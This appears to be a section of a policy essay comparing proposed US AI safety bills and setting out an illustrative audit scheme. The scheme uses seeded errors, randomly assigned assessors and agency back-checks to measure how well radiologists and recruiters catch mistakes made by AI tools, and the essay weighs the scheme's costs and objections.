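Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a system in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and developers may pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

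*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of early December, none of them law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and relies on independent verification organisations for the testing. A revised FRONTIER Act also relies on these organisations for testing, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Its sponsors were still collecting comments when they published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

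Embedded evaluators would see much more than an inspector who visits once a year, and the company couldn't fire them. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement at Boeing, which had its own employees act for the regulator. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things the company's way, even if the government pays them. Rotating them would reduce this risk but also lose some of their knowledge.

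The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in how companies develop their models. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

| | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Who supervises it? | Who can remove it? | Which overseers could it check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government | The government, or the company by switching | The deployer's, if the law says so |
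| Voluntary audits of AI developers | The developer | The developer | No public body yet | The developer | The developer's own staff |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The Commerce Department | The department, or the developer by switching | The developer's own staff |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Presumably the government | The Commerce Department | The government | The developer's own staff |

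### A combined arrangement

The illustrative arrangement below combines parts of these proposals with the assigned auditors and back-checks that worked in Gujarat. No country has tried it, and the figures are invented.

The provider tests oversight first, before sale. The scan reader's provider recruits ten radiologists and gives each a set of scans with 37 seeded errors. They catch 80% of the 370 errors, and the provider reports this and their false-alarm rate. The test would reveal a display that hides the system's mistakes, but it would not show how radiologists perform in a busy hospital. The provider could also improve its score by choosing obvious errors or unusually good radiologists.

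An outside assessor then repeats part of the test. A public agency draws the assessor by lottery from a licensed list and pays a fixed fee from a fund that providers finance. The assessor recruits its own radiologists and uses 100 errors that the provider hasn't seen. If radiologists catch only 65% of errors, the repeat test would usually expose a provider's claim of 80%, since the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. It would probably not expose a provider that reported 80% when the true rate was 75%. The assessor would also learn nothing about any particular hospital.

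Once the hospital is using the system, it adds 40 old scans a month under invented patients' names. The system's output is deliberately wrong for 20 of them and right for the rest, so a radiologist who recognises an invented patient can't assume the output is wrong. After a year the hospital has results for 240 errors, enough for a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The test would show the effects of tiredness, time pressure and poor training. It would miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and a hospital that wanted a good score could plant easy ones or warn its staff.

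Finally, an agency back-checks 30 of the country's 300 hospitals each year, chosen at random, and publishes the results. It uses the hospital's software but its own scans, and doesn't tell the radiologists when the test begins. Suppose that one hospital's figures look like this:

| Check | Seeded errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's test | 370 | 80% |
| Assessor's repeat | 100 | 77% |
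| Hospital's own seeding, over a year | 240 | 78% |
| Agency's back-check, over a month | 100 | 55% |

The assessor's result supports the provider's claim, so the design is probably sound. The hospital's figure is 23 points higher than the agency's, about twice the margin of error. Either the hospital's test was too easy, or something changed before the agency arrived. The agency's 100 errors would make wrong outputs about three times as common as usual that month. That would probably make radiologists more alert, so their normal detection rate could be even lower than 55%.

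The back-check would miss most hospitals in any one year. A hospital that reported false figures for five years would have a 41% chance of a visit (1 − 0.9⁵). The sample would also give only a rough estimate of the share of hospitals failing nationally. If nine of the 30 hospitals failed, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 46%.

### The same steps in hiring

The ranking tool's provider would need to run two tests. In one, recruiters see CVs that the tool has clearly misread, for example by overlooking a required degree. In the other, they choose among equally qualified applicants while the tool favours one group. The assessor would repeat part of each test. This would be a bigger change for the ranking tool than for the scan reader, because no outside body currently has to check a ranking tool before it is sold.

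A large employer could then add ten invented applicants a month whom the tool has wrongly ranked low. If a recruiter shortlists one, the software reveals the test and prompts the recruiter to choose a real applicant instead. This would catch recruiters who accept rankings without opening the CVs. It would miss a preference for one group that develops gradually, so the employer would have to repeat the test occasionally with equally qualified applicants.

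The agency's back-check might be easier here than in a hospital, because anyone can apply for a job. If the assessor's file listed the kinds of CV the tool tends to misread, the agency could send in such CVs under invented names. It could then ask the employer for its logs to see which applications the tool had ranked wrongly and whether a recruiter had noticed.

### How much would need new law?

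Seeding errors could start soonest, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and the scan reader's instructions could require it. Assigning the assessor would need a change in the law in most cases. Article 75(1e), under which the Commission entrusts certain assessments to notified bodies, is the nearest precedent in the AI Act, but it covers very few systems. For the ranking tool, the Commission would first have to use its power to require assessment by a notified body.

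### Can small deployers afford it?

At two minutes a scan, 40 extra scans would take a large hospital's radiologists 80 minutes a month, and someone would have to prepare the cases. A clinic that reads only 100 scans a month couldn't add 40 more. If it added four a month, two of them with errors, it would have 24 scans with errors after a year and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

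The provider could supply the cases and combine the results from many clinics. Fifty clinics would produce 1,200 errors a year, enough to show whether the design causes problems in small workplaces. A terrible clinic would also stand out, for example if it caught four errors out of 24 when most clinics caught 14. This arrangement could answer the objection about cost, but small deployers would still be unable to make precise claims about their own oversight. An average clinic, for example, could never prove that its oversight was better than mediocre.

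### Would it expose secrets?

The July FRONTIER Act has reasonable safeguards for providers who might object to a randomly chosen assessor examining their systems. Developers can impose narrowly tailored security rules on the checker and, if they explain why, remove trade secrets from the public version of a report. A detection rate reveals very little about how the software works. In the EU, the provider or the agency would have to publish the rate, because notified bodies are bound to secrecy.

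Publishing the test cases would let providers tune their software to them and hospitals train staff on them, but outsiders can't judge whether the test was too easy if the cases stay secret. The agency could publish a batch of old cases each year and replace them with new ones, which seems a good enough compromise.

### Could the seeded errors do harm?

Staff who review invented patients have less time for real ones, and a software fault could put an invented report into a real patient's record. The hospital could pause the seeding when the department is busy, but it would then not measure oversight when oversight is most likely to fail. Staff might also start to distrust correct outputs because they know some are wrong on purpose. The false-alarm rate would show whether this was happening.

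For ordinary scan reading, these risks seem small compared with never knowing how many bleeds the radiologists miss. But the objection is decisive where someone has to act within seconds or minutes and the software can't intercept a mistake in time. For emergency triage, for example, the hospital would have to use simulations, which show less about normal work.

### Surveillance of the overseers

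Seeded errors produce a score for every radiologist and recruiter, which an employer could use to discipline them. That would be unpopular, and it would be unfair because the scores would be too unreliable. If ten radiologists share 240 seeded errors a year, each sees 24. If Buser and colleagues' airport results carried over, scores based on 24 errors would have a reliability of only about 0.36, so most of the difference between two radiologists' scores would be noise.

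The hospital could report results only for the whole department and keep individual scores from managers. But someone would have to decide what to do about a radiologist who missed nearly every error, since patients would be at risk. Recruiters, who usually have less job security than radiologists, would have even more reason to worry. A promise from management would be easy to break, so this objection stands unless the law or a staff agreement limits how employers can use the scores.

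### Too few specialists

If each back-check takes two specialists four weeks, a team of six could just manage 30 hospitals a year, but checking all 300 would take about 55 people. That covers only one type of medical software, and the agency would need more people to check AI used in hiring, credit, education and every other high-risk area.

A shared set of test cases and a standard procedure would help, because specialists could design a test once and less specialised staff could run it. The July FRONTIER Act lets an assessor subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible, so one without a psychologist could bring one in. But agencies, assessors and providers would all recruit from the same small group of specialists, which is probably the strongest practical objection. A government that took it seriously would start with a few uses where missed errors do the most damage,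 and leave the rest with weaker checks for years.

### Capture of the agency that assigns the assessors

Under this arrangement, a provider can't reward a lenient assessor with more work, but it can still try to influence the agency. A lottery prevents the agency from giving a favoured provider an easy assessor, but the agency could still fill the list with lenient ones or set the fee too low to cover a proper test.

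The agency that chooses the assessors should leave the back-checks to a different body, because it would be embarrassed to find that its assessors had done badly. US hospital inspections already work a little like this, since state inspectors repeat some of the private accreditors' visits. Both bodies should publish their results for each assessor, so that researchers and journalists can see whether any assessor always reports higher detection rates than the back-checks find.

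Capture would then require influence over two bodies instead of one. However, the same government would probably fund both and could weaken them by cutting their budgets or replacing their leaders. That part of the objection remains valid, and it applies to every arrangement that relies on a public authority.
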